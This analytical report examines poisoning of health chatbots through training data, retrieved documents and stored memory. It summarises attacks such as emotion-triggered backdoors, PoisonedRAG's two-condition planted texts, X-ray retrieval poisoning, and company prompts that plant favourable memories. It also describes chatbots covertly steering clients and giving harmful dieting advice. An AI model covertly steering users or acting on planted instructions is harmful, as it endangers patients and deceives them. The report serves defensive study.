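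Dutta and colleagues' attack requires a violent request as well as anger, so an angry man who asked for help with sleep should not trigger it. They tested for accidental triggering with 200 requests: 50 violent ones without a trigger, 100 harmless ones without a trigger, and 50 harmless ones with a trigger. Llama-3.1-8B, with 10% of its preference examples poisoned, gave harmful answers to 28.1% of the requests. Only 25% were violent, so the model must have given harmful answers to some harmless requests too. Dutta and colleagues don't report how many of those contained a trigger. The version poisoned with a rare word as its trigger gave harmful answers to 28.0%, so emotion may not have been the cause.

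A backdoor with a common trigger could affect many people. If a counselling service had 100,000 conversations a month and 0.5% of them contained the trigger, then at an 84% success rate the chatbot would name an antidepressant in about 420 of those 500 conversations. A backdoor triggered by a rare nonsense word would affect almost none of the service's clients.

But this reach also raises the attacker's risk of discovery. If a share p of conversations contain the trigger, the chance that n randomly chosen conversations include at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.5% and n = 1,000, it is about 99%, so a reviewer of that many conversations would almost certainly come across an affected reply. The reviewer would probably notice a chatbot that names antidepressants unprompted, but would be much less likely to notice one that steers clients more gently.

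### Three invented replies

Steering counts as harmful here if it moves clients towards something bad for them or serves someone else's interest without the clients' knowledge. Suppose the man who can't sleep already takes an antidepressant his doctor prescribed, and three different chatbots answer him.

The first chatbot tells him that the tablets are numbing his grief and that he should stop taking them tonight. Even a single reply like this is harmful, because stopping an antidepressant suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms or a relapse. It is also harmful steering if poisoned data made the chatbot lead clients towards that decision more often than it otherwise would. A tester can check the advice against a clear rule that a prescribed drug should be changed only with the prescriber. Suggesting that he ask his doctor about side effects would not break this rule. Xia and colleagues cite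 a 2026 lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT guided a woman with epilepsy to stop her medication and hide this from her doctors, but they don't present it as a case of poisoning.

The second chatbot recommends a paid sleep app. It mentions the app's breathing exercises when the man says he is anxious, and its discussion groups when he says he is lonely. Each suggestion might be reasonable, and the app might help. It is still harmful steering if someone planted the preference to sell subscriptions, because the man believes the chatbot chose the advice for his benefit, whereas he could discount an openly labelled advertisement. One conversation would not be enough to show that the preference was planted, but if a clean model recommended the app in 2 of 100 similar conversations and this chatbot recommended it in 60, the difference would be hard to explain innocently.

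The third chatbot tells him that he cannot sleep because the divorce has revived feelings about his parents, and it keeps returning to his childhood. A psychoanalytic therapist might consider this good work, while a cognitive behavioural therapist might say it distracts him from a treatable sleep problem. The ratings that exposed the second chatbot would not settle this disagreement, because raters from the two schools would score the same reply differently, and averaging their scores would hide the dispute.

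Comparing the third chatbot with a clean model could show that it steers clients, but finding out whether the steering harms them would take a clinical trial. The clean model isn't neutral either, because it learned from counsellors with their own habits and loyalties. PsyDT, for example, aims to reproduce one counsellor's personal style. If the developer chose the psychoanalytic approach and told clients about it, the steering isn't hidden. If members of that school secretly planted dialogues to spread their method, it is data poisoning, even if they are sincere and the steering does no harm. The man would read the same words in either case, so an investigator would have to find out who supplied the training dialogues and why.

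## Poisoned sources and memories at the moment of answering

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait until a developer trains a model on it, but a planted document can change a health chatbot's answer as soon as the chatbot retrieves it. A note planted in the chatbot's memory can also affect a user's later conversations.

### How a planted document reaches an answer

When the woman on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, a typical retrieval system turns her question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It has already done the same for every passage in its database. It scores each passage by how close its embedding is to the question's, then gives the k highest-scoring passages to the model. Suppose k is 5 and the fifth-best genuine passage scores 0.74. A planted passage must score above 0.74 to take its place, or it has no effect on the answer.

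Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions for such an attack. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the technical name for answering from retrieved documents.) If D is the database, D* the set of planted documents and a* the false answer that the attacker wants for a question q, each planted document d* should satisfy:

- **Retrieval:** d* is among the k passages in D + D* that score highest for q;
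- **Generation:** the model answers q with a* when d* is the only document it reads.

The two conditions can conflict. A text that closely resembles the question may rank first but not change the model's answer, and a text that would change the answer may rank too low to be retrieved. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each planted text in two parts, one for each condition.

The researchers tested the attack on 100 general-knowledge questions from each of three collections, whose databases held 2.7 to 8.8 million passages. They planted five texts per question, and each system retrieved five passages. In the harder test, the attacker could not see the database or query the retriever or the model. With PaLM 2, a Google model of the time, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from the Natural Questions collection. Across all eight models tested on that collection, including GPT-4, the success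 rate was 88% to 97%.

Zou and colleagues also tested texts that met only one condition. Each cell below gives the share of retrieved passages that were planted, followed by the attack success rate.

| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resembles the question only | 100%, 3% | 100%, 6% | 100%, 2% |
| Supports the false answer only | 48%, 69% | 99%, 100% | 36%, 57% |
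| Does both | 96%, 97% | 100%, 99% | 89%, 91% |

The bottom row mainly shows how a model answers when almost nothing it retrieves contradicts the attacker's claim. On Natural Questions, an average of 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted. The middle row is more worrying for health advice because those texts were ordinary false prose, with nothing added to improve their ranking, and the attack still succeeded more than half the time. On Natural Questions they made up about half of the retrieved text on average, though some questions may have had only planted passages and others none.

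The researchers knew the exact wording of each question and put their texts straight into the database. A stranger's web page would have to compete in a search engine that probably also ranks pages partly by the site's reputation, and match questions that people word in many ways. An insider at a clinic could come much closer to the experiment's conditions by adding a file to the clinic's own database.

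### Later tests, and tests on medicine

Planting all five of the passages a system retrieves would be hard for an attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allows only one planted text per question, so a system that retrieves five would also give the model four that the attacker didn't plant. The paper's two attacks still manipulated the systems' answers on several datasets and outperformed earlier attacks.

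Writing plausible false evidence about medicine is not difficult either. *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026) used a language model to write false evidence and false chains of reasoning for its benchmark, each supporting a particular wrong answer to a medical question. After the researchers filtered out weaker texts, medical reviewers in a blinded audit judged 93.9% of the remaining ones plausible and supportive of the wrong answer. The success rate for a first draft would be lower, but an attacker can also discard failed drafts.

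A document that was accurate when written can have the same effect once it is out of date. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) examines cases in which outdated documents override answers that a model would have got right without them. GPT-4o's rates of poisoned answers were 62% and 49% in two versions of the paper's medical test. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the first rate to 53% and made no real difference to the second. These are cases of careless curation, since nobody planted the documents to mislead a chatbot.

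*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) used health questions from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. The harmful documents were either existing ones that people had labelled as such or new ones that the researchers generated for the attack. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite that work as showing that such evidence significantly misleads clinical reasoning. They also point out that most attacks unrealistically assume the attacker knows users' questions in advance.

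### An attack through medical images

Yang, Zheng and colleagues removed that assumption in an attack on systems that retrieve images and text together. Given a new chest X-ray, such a system finds the most similar X-rays in its database and passes them to the model with their written reports. Chest X-rays look much alike, so one close to a typical image will closely match many new ones. The researchers made tiny changes to 40 images to bring them closer to typical images, then attached misleading reports. The planted entries made up less than 1% of each database. The attacker still needs a sample of similar images, which the researchers say could be extracted by querying the system.

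They used two collections of chest X-rays with reports (IU-XRay and MIMIC-CXR) and three of tissue images (CRC100k, MHIST and PCam). The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-5 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and LLaVA-Med, a specialised medical model. In one set-up with IU-XRay, a planted entry was the top result for 32.6% of queries and among the top five for 75.9%.

Those percentages cover only the retrieval condition. To measure the effect on answers, the researchers gave the model only the top result and tested its accuracy on several tasks. The table shows scores with a clean database and with a poisoned one, all using the same retriever, SigLIP. The researchers rescaled accuracy so that 0 means no better than guessing and 100 means perfect.

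| Model | X-ray questions, true or false (MIMIC-CXR) | X-ray questions, multiple choice (MIMIC-CXR) | Tissue classification (MHIST) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.7 → 27.8 | 71.4 → 63.4 | 74.4 → 55.5 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 77.8 → 71.7 | 81.0 → 73.0 | 67.0 → 55.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.1 → 44.6 | 55.6 → 48.0 | 0 → 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 → 35.1 | 61.9 → 55.0 | 70.7 → 53.0 |
| LLaVA-Med | 68.9 → 58.9 | 11.1 → 11.2 | 78.0 → 65.6 |

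Yang, Zheng and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across all the tasks, models and retrievers in their main comparison. This figure isn't directly comparable with the success rate reported for PoisonedRAG. Zou and colleagues counted how often a system gave one chosen false answer to a question they had prepared for, whereas Yang, Zheng and colleagues tried to lower accuracy on questions nobody had seen. Their average also includes the many queries for which the system retrieved no planted entry.

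When the system did retrieve one, the damage could be much greater. On CRC100k, GPT-4o scored 93.3 with clean retrieval and 46.7 with no retrieval at all, but 0 on the queries that returned a planted entry. Retrieval had made it worse than the model alone. (The researchers don't give a clean score for those particular queries, which might have been harder than average.)

### Why vague errors may work better than plain ones

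The misleading reports were wrong in subtle ways. They overstated or understated how serious a finding was, replaced a disease with another that looks similar on a scan, or misstated how urgently the patient needed follow-up. Yang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a model trained on a lot of medical data will reject or correct a plainly wrong diagnosis, but is less likely to reject one that a competent doctor might have made.

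Bayes' rule shows why this is plausible. Treat the model as if it weighed a document against what it had already learned:

odds after reading = odds before reading × strength of the document.

Suppose a report multiplies the odds of whatever diagnosis it gives by 20. If the model starts with odds of 1 to 1,000 on an absurd diagnosis, the report raises them only to 1 to 50, or about 2%. If it starts with odds of 1 to 2 on a disease that looks similar, the same report raises them to 10 to 1, or about 91%. Likewise, a page that played down the risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin would conflict less with the many warnings a model has learned than a page calling the combination perfectly safe, and it might be enough to persuade the woman to take the tablets.

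The experiments don't directly establish that vague errors work better than plainly wrong ones. In one test, the researchers kept the altered images but restored the original reports, and the models' performance recovered. This shows that the misleading text caused the drop in performance, but the test didn't compare it with blunter text. Their attack also beat an older one, adapted from text-only systems, in most comparisons, but the two attacks differed in how their reports were retrieved as well as how they were worded. A fair test would compare vague and plainly wrong reports attached to the same images.

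The reports were hard for people to spot. Two doctoral candidates in medicine searched for them among 200 medical texts. Their average F1 score, which combines missed texts and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were altered and 0.09 when only two were. The score falls quickly when altered texts are rare, so 0.09 does not necessarily mean total failure. A reader who found both altered texts but wrongly flagged 42 genuine ones would get the same score.

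### False claims in hospital notes and on Reddit

In a larger study, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation*, published in The Lancet Digital Health, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to false medical claims in three kinds of text. Physicians inserted one false recommendation into each of a set of real hospital discharge notes, and chose 140 examples of misinformation from online forums. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, physicians also wrote and validated 300 short clinical scenarios.

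Live Science's *Rectal garlic insertion for immune support* reports that the researchers tested 20 models with over 3.4 million prompts. The models accepted false claims about 9% of the time when the claims were in casual, Reddit-style language and 46% of the time when they were in discharge notes. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) also reports that 20 models were tested, but Mount Sinai, where several of the researchers work, reports nine models and more than a million prompts.

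The basic prompt asked the models to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information, which makes the 46% more troubling. Patients don't usually tell a health chatbot to look for errors in its sources.

The forum posts repeated popular myths, while physicians invented the false recommendations in the discharge notes. The comparison therefore does not show that a planted document would be five times as persuasive if its author wrote it like a doctor. Live Science wrongly says that the models saw "the exact same claim" in both styles. The myths may have been easier to reject because the training data contain many articles debunking them, which they would not for a newly invented recommendation. The discharge notes were also genuine apart from one sentence, so each mistake appeared among a lot of sound medicine.

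The models seldom accepted false claims in the third set of material, the short scenarios, even though physicians had written them. This is another reason to doubt that a clinical tone is enough to persuade a model.

The researchers also presented the claims with ten kinds of faulty argument. Most made the models more sceptical or had little effect, and an appeal to popularity cut acceptance from nearly a third overall to roughly an eighth. An appeal to authority made acceptance more likely. An attacker would therefore probably gain more from an invented guideline or a false professional title than from claiming that everybody uses a treatment. Live Science wrongly gives a senior clinician's endorsement as an example of something that made models more sceptical.

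Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted fewer than 25%. The overall figures may therefore overstate the risk for the largest commercial chatbots. However, some small models did well, and one model appeared resistant only because it declined to answer in the required format.

Omar and colleagues put the false text directly into the prompt, which assumes that a planted document has already met the first condition. The models also had no other search results that might have contradicted the claim. The study is useful evidence about the second condition, and it suggests that one false sentence in an otherwise accurate medical document could be especially hard for a model to catch. It did not measure how often a search would return such a document.

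### Companies that plant notes in an assistant's memory

Companies have already tried memory poisoning on the public. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, all designed to make AI assistants remember the companies favourably. Its researchers found them over 60 days while reviewing links to AI assistants in email traffic. Many of the links were behind website buttons for summarising a page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

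At least one of the companies was a health service, which asked the assistant to remember it as a source of expertise. Microsoft says that several prompts concerned health-advice or financial sites, but doesn't count the health cases separately. All the companies were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. The practice meets the definition of data poisoning because the companies set out to change the assistant's later answers, though some may have thought of it as ordinary search marketing.

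Microsoft counted attempts, but it does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note, or how often a stored note changed a later recommendation. It says only that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviour in its Copilot assistant. The sample came from email, so it would have missed buttons that people saw only while browsing. Microsoft's examples of harm, such as a business owner who loses money on cryptocurrency, are hypothetical, and none concerns medicine. Microsoft also sells security software, so its warning that "your AI assistant may already be compromised" deserves some caution.

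A poisoned memory would probably affect health advice, though nobody has measured the effect. If the woman's assistant has a note that a supplement company is an expert on headaches, it may turn to that company's website when she asks what she can take instead of ibuprofen. The note contains no false statement about any drug. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a site might also trust the comments on it, which strangers can write. In that case, a poisoned memory would make retrieval poisoning easier.

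### Where prompt injection ends and memory poisoning begins

The companies' messages were prompt injections, because they slipped a command into what the assistant took to be the user's own request. They became memory poisoning only if the assistant saved the note. In the notation used earlier, the injected command enters through the user's message u or a retrieved page r, and lasts for one conversation. The assistant then updates its memory:

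m (next conversation) = update(m, this conversation).

If the new memory contains the attacker's claim, it can change later answers even after the command is gone. An investigator can check by closing the conversation, avoiding the original page and asking a related question in a new chat. If the assistant still favours the company, but stops after the user deletes the memory, the memory was the cause.

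Prompt injection and memory poisoning can each happen without the other. An injected command to recommend a painkiller in the current answer doesn't affect the assistant's memory if the assistant saves nothing. Memory can also be poisoned without a hidden command, for example if the assistant reads a planted page and records its false claim as a fact about the user's treatment, or if someone with access to the user's phone edits the notes.

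### Retrieval and memory compared with training data

The comparison below is based mostly on how the systems work, because the experiments in this section didn't measure how quickly an operator could find and remove a planted document.

| | Training data | Retrieved documents | Stored memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Takes effect when a developer trains and releases a new model | Takes effect once the search index includes the page | Takes effect in the next conversation |
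| **Reach** | Everyone who uses the model, even when it doesn't search | Users of any system that searches the same source, but only for questions where the page ranks high enough | One user, though possibly on many subjects |
| **Persistence** | As long as the model is in use, unless later training weakens it | As long as the page stays in the index and keeps its rank | Until someone deletes or replaces the note |
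| **Removal** | New training, which may not undo every effect | Deleting the page or blocking the site | Deleting the note, if the user thinks to look |

Retrieval poisoning also takes much less text than poisoning a pretraining corpus. In a system that retrieves five passages, two planted ones make up about 40% of the retrieved text, however much true text exists elsewhere. Popular subjects still have some protection because more good pages compete for the five places. It would be easier to get a planted page retrieved for an uncommon pair of drugs, just as it would be easier to dominate the training text about them.

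This makes retrieval the better target for an outsider who wants results soon, such as a supplement seller. *TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence, notes that poisoning retrieval requires only access to the document collection. When a chatbot searches the open web, anyone who can publish a page might gain that access, and clinics' ordinary marketing can get into the results the same way.

The method works only if the chatbot runs a search. If the chatbot answers the woman from its weights alone, a planted page has no effect, though a false claim learned in training might. An operator can also log which pages the system retrieved for each answer and trace a bad answer to its source, which nobody can do by reading a model's weights.

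Removing the page stops it from influencing future searches, but copies may survive on other sites, and people who have already received the bad advice won't know that anything has changed.

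## False and promotional material that no attacker planted

A chatbot can repeat a false claim from a page whose author never thought about chatbots. This is careless curation by the developer or operator who chose the sources. The page's author may be honestly mistaken or selling something.

A woman on warfarin who takes ibuprofen because a chatbot called it safe has the same risk of bleeding whether the claim came from a saboteur or a badly researched blog. Bad advice included in training data by accident could cause emergent misalignment, just as planted advice could.

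Intent affects which defences work, because an attacker can adapt to them. Suppose a filter catches 95% of false medical pages. A mistaken author writes one page, which has a 5% chance of getting through. An attacker can write 50 versions, and if the filter judged each one independently, at least one would get through with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The real figure would be lower because versions of the same page resemble each other, and in Graf and colleagues' study, repeatedly revising planted comments did not significantly increase how often they survived filtering. Still, a filter's record against honest mistakes tends to overstate how well it stops attackers. Operators can also look for corrections that honest authors and publishers issue, but an attacker has no reason to publish one.

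### A disease invented as a test

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly turned the eyelids pink. She told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that she wanted to show her students how information gets into large language models.

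She began in March with posts on the blogging site Medium, then released two preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024) went online on 26 April, 11 days after she submitted it. *Bixonimania* (2024), which she presented as a report of a randomised trial, followed on 6 May.

She filled both preprints with signs that they were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser", and his university doesn't exist. The listed funder was the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". The first preprint includes thanks to a professor for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise and the statement that "this entire paper is made up". In the second, the participants are "fifty made-up individuals", some of them sorted into skin types Q to Z on a scale that runs from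 I to VI. Both preprints put blue light at 500 to 700 nanometres, which is roughly green to red. The name of the supposed eye condition was also a clue, because doctors use "mania" for a psychiatric state.

Anyone who read either paper in full would have realized it was a joke, but a chatbot may not have received the whole paper. The first preprint's abstract states that bixonimania affects about 1 in 90,000 people and that a computer model detected it with 92% accuracy, without admitting that the disease is fictional. A retrieval system that passed on only the abstract would have left out the most obvious warnings. The papers' format may also have made chatbots more likely to accept the claims, since the models Omar and colleagues tested accepted false claims more often in hospital notes than in forum-style posts.

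On 13 April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", according to *Πάσχετε από bixonimania;* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The article also reports that Google's Gemini attributed the condition to blue light and recommended seeing an eye doctor. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some of these answers followed direct questions about bixonimania, but Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* notes that others followed questions about eyelid discolouration from blue light.

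When Osmanovic Thunström described only her symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They named bixonimania, the fake diagnosis, only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen, so a patient who stopped after the first reply would probably not have seen it.

### Why the first answers probably came from retrieval

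Osmanovic Thunström planned the experiment around training data from Common Crawl, but the dates suggest that the first answers came from web searches, though only the companies' logs could confirm this. Copilot answered two days before she submitted the first preprint, so it cannot have used either paper. The blog posts were only about four weeks old, long enough for a search engine to index them but hardly long enough for a developer to train a model on them and release it.

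Copilot might also have found nothing and made something up. A chatbot asked directly about an unfamiliar disease may assume that the disease exists, and "intriguing and relatively rare" is vague enough to fit almost anything. Answers that named bixonimania when the user had not are much better evidence that models picked up the false material, because a model is unlikely to invent the same word by chance. One chatbot's prevalence figure is also much better evidence. Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed* reports that the figure was one in 90,000, which matches the first preprint's abstract.

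Osmanovic Thunström planted the material to see whether chatbots would repeat it, so the experiment comes close to the definition of data poisoning. It is still good evidence of careless selection, because she did little to get past any checks. She ran no mass campaign, and she expected some filter or human reviewer to keep the preprints out. If a system lets through a paper containing a statement that it is made up, it is unlikely to stop a sincere paper with a subtle mistake.

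The experiment is weaker evidence about familiar medical subjects, because at first every page about bixonimania was false. Two blog posts and two preprints would probably have much less effect on an answer about warfarin and ibuprofen.

### The journal article and the retraction

The invented disease then appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. In November 2024, Cureus published Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. It described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition and said that research on the mechanism was under way. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real. That is plausible, since some systems may rank a journal article above a preprint, but she gave no figures comparing chatbots'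 answers before and after it appeared.

Cureus retracted the article 16 months later, on 30 March 2026. Its notice, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra's *Retraction* (2026), gives the reason as three irrelevant references, including one to a fictitious disease, and adds that the authors disagree with the decision. In early April, Nature published an account of the experiment. The preprint server withdrew *Bixonimania* on 10 April, after 23 months online, for "fabricated and non-authentic content". It has also taken down the first preprint.

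Chatbots' answers changed at around the same time. Straight Arrow News reports that the month before it ran its own test, Perplexity, an AI search engine, was still calling bixonimania an emerging disease, while ChatGPT said it was probably made up or a fringe idea. In the outlet's test, Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT did not mention bixonimania when asked about dark circles or sore, itchy eyes. When asked about it directly, all three said it wasn't a real disease.

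OpenAI said that its current models give safer and more accurate health information than earlier ones, and Google said that the earlier answers came from older models, according to Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real*. Both statements may be true, but the new answers are poor evidence for them. By then many online articles explained the hoax, so a chatbot with no better filter than before could have found the correct answer by searching. Researchers would need to invent another disease to test whether the systems had become better at filtering out false material.

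### Retracted papers and invented references

A retraction can warn human readers without affecting a chatbot. A model trained before the retraction has already learned from the paper, and a retrieval system may find the paper but not the notice. The Cureus notice doesn't contain the word "bixonimania", so a search for that word could easily miss it.

Thelwall and colleagues tested this more widely in 2025 by asking a version of ChatGPT to assess the quality of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. They repeated the request 30 times for each paper, and none of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or the concerns. They also asked whether each of 61 claims from retracted papers was true, and about two thirds of the answers leaned towards yes. Some of those answers may have been correct, because journals also retract papers for plagiarism or faulty ethical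 approval, and the findings in such papers can be true. The failure to mention retractions in the reports is more worrying, since a reader would want to know about a retraction whatever the reason for it. A chatbot that searched the web for each paper might do better.

Language models also add to the false material in the scientific record. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that 89% of biomedical papers published at the end of 2025 showed signs that a language model had helped write them. In an earlier audit of open-access papers, the same researchers flagged thousands of references as suspected fabrications. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

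A later model may train on these papers and treat a nonexistent study as real. This can happen without anyone intending harm. One model makes up a reference, a hurried author fails to check it, and a developer takes the journal's reputation as a sign of quality. The developer could catch many such references by looking up each title and identifier, because a fabricated reference often has a real identifier that belongs to an unrelated paper. This check would not have caught the bixonimania reference, because the preprint was online.

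### Private clinics among a chatbot's sources

Companies that sell treatments have a reason to publish a lot about them, and chatbots often link to what they publish. Researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada asked six chatbots about stem cells for Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The questions included whether stem cells can cure Alzheimer's disease and whether they are good for autism. The researchers ran 540 queries in total, testing each chatbot from Toronto, Montreal, New York, London and Paris.

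The chatbots supplied 5,025 links. Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026) reports that 23.4% of the sources were for-profit businesses selling treatments to consumers. Research institutions made up 49.1%, and governments and other public institutions only 3.7%. The commercial share varied enormously:

| Chatbot | Share of sources that were for-profit medical providers |
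|---|---|
| Llama | 53% |
| Gemini | 28% |
| ChatGPT | 24% |
| DeepSeek | 8% |
| Claude | 4% |
| Grok | 0.8% |

All six chatbots answered the same questions, so the amount of advertising on the web can't by itself explain why one relied on clinics for half its sources and another for almost none. The chatbots may use different search engines, and their operators may rank or exclude sites differently. In either case, the operator has some control over the result. But a low share of commercial sources doesn't make the answers good. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) describes a separate test from February 2025, in which Grok gave more highly problematic answers than chance would predict.

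Many of the stem-cell businesses made unsupported claims that they could treat the three conditions, according to Jeremy Snyder, who led the Simon Fraser study. The researchers also cite earlier findings that clinics selling unproven stem-cell treatments exaggerate the benefits, play down the risks and borrow the language of research. But the 23.4% figure counts links, not answers that repeated a misleading claim, and a chatbot could link to a clinic while warning that its treatment is unproven.

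In the test that HealthDay describes, two experts rated five chatbots' answers about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. They judged 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% that were highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, worse on stem cells, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance. Commercial promotion is common in the last three subjects, which fits the idea that it affects the answers, but the researchers chose questions prone to misinformation and did not trace any error to its source. The chatbots they tested are also more than a year old.

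### Marketing or poisoning?

Most of the clinics' pages are probably marketing aimed at patients, not data poisoning, but they may still mislead the parent of an autistic child. Snyder observes that chatbots present such information as established truth, with a small link to a source that appears reputable, so a parent may not realise that the information comes from a seller.

Some pages are harder to classify. Of the for-profit links, 17.3% led to clinics that offer applied behaviour analysis, a therapy for autistic people that does not involve stem cells. These links made up about 4% of all sources, roughly the same share as those from governments and other public institutions. The researchers, who had not asked about this therapy, believe the clinics created pages about stem cells purely to appear in related searches.

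If that claim is right, these clinics deliberately altered the data that a search system consults. This is data poisoning if they wanted to change what chatbots say, but not if they only wanted to rank higher in an ordinary search engine. The companies that Microsoft caught planting notes in assistants' memories are easier to classify because they addressed their text to the assistant.

An operator can act without knowing the clinics' motives. When a question is about whether a treatment works, it can exclude sources that sell the treatment, which would remove honest, exaggerating and manipulative clinics alike. Motives matter afterwards, because a clinic that wrote its page to be found may move the same claims to a site that looks like a patients' charity, which the rule would miss. A clinic that wrote only for patients will probably leave its page as it is.

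### Counselling data from forums and language models

Real therapy sessions are private, so developers of counselling chatbots often train them on public forum posts or on dialogues that another language model wrote. This material can be unsuitable even if every sentence in it is true. Someone who replies to a forum post may never hear from the poster again, so they have to fit all their advice into one reply. A model trained on such replies may learn to give a man who can't sleep a page of suggestions, when a counsellor would first ask him what keeps him awake.

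A therapist's reply isn't necessarily a good training example. *CounselBench* (2025) asked 100 mental-health professionals to rate answers to questions from CounselChat, a forum where therapists reply to the public. The raters often preferred language models' answers to the therapists', but they also flagged safety problems in the models' answers, such as medical advice that a counsellor isn't authorised to give. Ratings of single answers may favour long and polished ones, so they don't show that a model would be the better counsellor over a whole conversation.

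When a language model writes the training dialogues, it can repeat the same bad habit in thousands of them, whereas forum users' bad habits vary from person to person. If the model tends to agree with everything the client says, a chatbot trained on its dialogues will probably do so too. Krestnikov's experiments with mathematics suggest that models are less robust to consistent errors than to random ones, although nobody has tested this in counselling.

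Poor data may already limit the quality of some counselling models. It could help explain why the clean models that Xia and colleagues trained on PsyDial scored low, although the models' small size may also have contributed. Improving the dataset is difficult when experts disagree as much as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, because removing replies that one expert dislikes may remove some that another considers good.

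### Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot

At the end of May 2023, the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, withdrew its chatbot Tessa after users complained that it was giving dieting advice. Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had had an eating disorder, reported that Tessa had told her to count calories, weigh herself every week and aim for a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day. Many websites give similar advice to people who want to lose weight, but in someone with an eating disorder it can encourage the behaviour that makes them ill.

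The original Tessa could not have made up such advice, because university researchers had designed it to choose from replies that people had written in advance. They had tested it in a randomised trial with 700 women at risk of an eating disorder. The women who used it became less worried about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

NPR, the US public radio network, reported in June 2023 that Cass, the company that ran the software, had since added a feature that used generative AI to answer questions. Cass said its contract with NEDA covered the change. NEDA said nobody had told it about this and that it would not have approved the change.

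The software change is therefore the most likely cause. It let Tessa generate new answers, so the trial of the scripted version was no longer good evidence that the chatbot was safe. The data may also have contributed if the model was trained on ordinary health websites, which contain a lot of weight-loss advice. But neither Cass nor NEDA has published what data the new feature was trained on or retrieved, and there is no sign that anyone tampered with it.

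When Tessa's developers reviewed earlier conversations, they found that the original scripted version sometimes misunderstood distressed messages and replied with cheerful encouragement. Those replies could be hurtful, but they don't explain the calorie targets, because a scripted chatbot can only recommend a calorie deficit if somebody has written that recommendation into its script.

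## Looking for poison before a system is released

Protecting patients from poisoned advice involves three separate tasks: finding poisoned data before a model trains on it, checking whether a finished model is poisoned, and removing the effect. A developer can do well at one and fail at another. For example, a scanner can identify a trigger that nobody knows how to disable.

### What data checks miss

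A quality filter is usually a small model that scores each page by how closely it resembles text the developer considers good, such as encyclopaedia articles. The developer drops pages that score below a threshold. The score depends on how a page is written, so the filter may keep a fluent article that wrongly calls ibuprofen safe with warfarin and drop a misspelt forum post by a patient who bled after taking both. This helps explain why the filters that Graf and colleagues tested barely distinguished planted comments from genuine ones.

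Duplicate detection removes exact copies, which software finds by comparing digital fingerprints, and near copies, which it finds by counting the runs of words that two pages share. This stops an attacker who posts one article on 250 sites, but not one who rewords it each time. Removing duplicates can even help the second attacker. Suppose 1,000 pharmacy sites carry the same paragraph warning about the two drugs, and an attacker publishes 50 false paragraphs of the same length, all worded differently. The false paragraphs make up about 5% of the total (50 of 1,050). If the developer keeps only one copy of the warning, they make up 98% (50 of 51). The change would be smaller in a real corpus, which would contain many other warnings.

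Provenance is a record of where a piece of data came from and who has changed it. It can show that a file is the one its publisher released, but not that the contents are correct. The Cureus article that cited bixonimania, for example, had named authors, a journal and a date. Provenance is more useful once someone has found a false document, because they can use the record to find everything else from the same contributor. An attacker can make that search harder by using many accounts.

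Developers can also restrict themselves to vetted sources, such as drug labels, clinical guidelines and textbooks. A supplement seller would find it hard to change a national drug reference. But patients write "my blood thinner" and "the water tablet", and a model trained only on drug labels may not recognize these terms. Vetted text is also scarce in many languages, and there is far too little of it to pretrain a large model.

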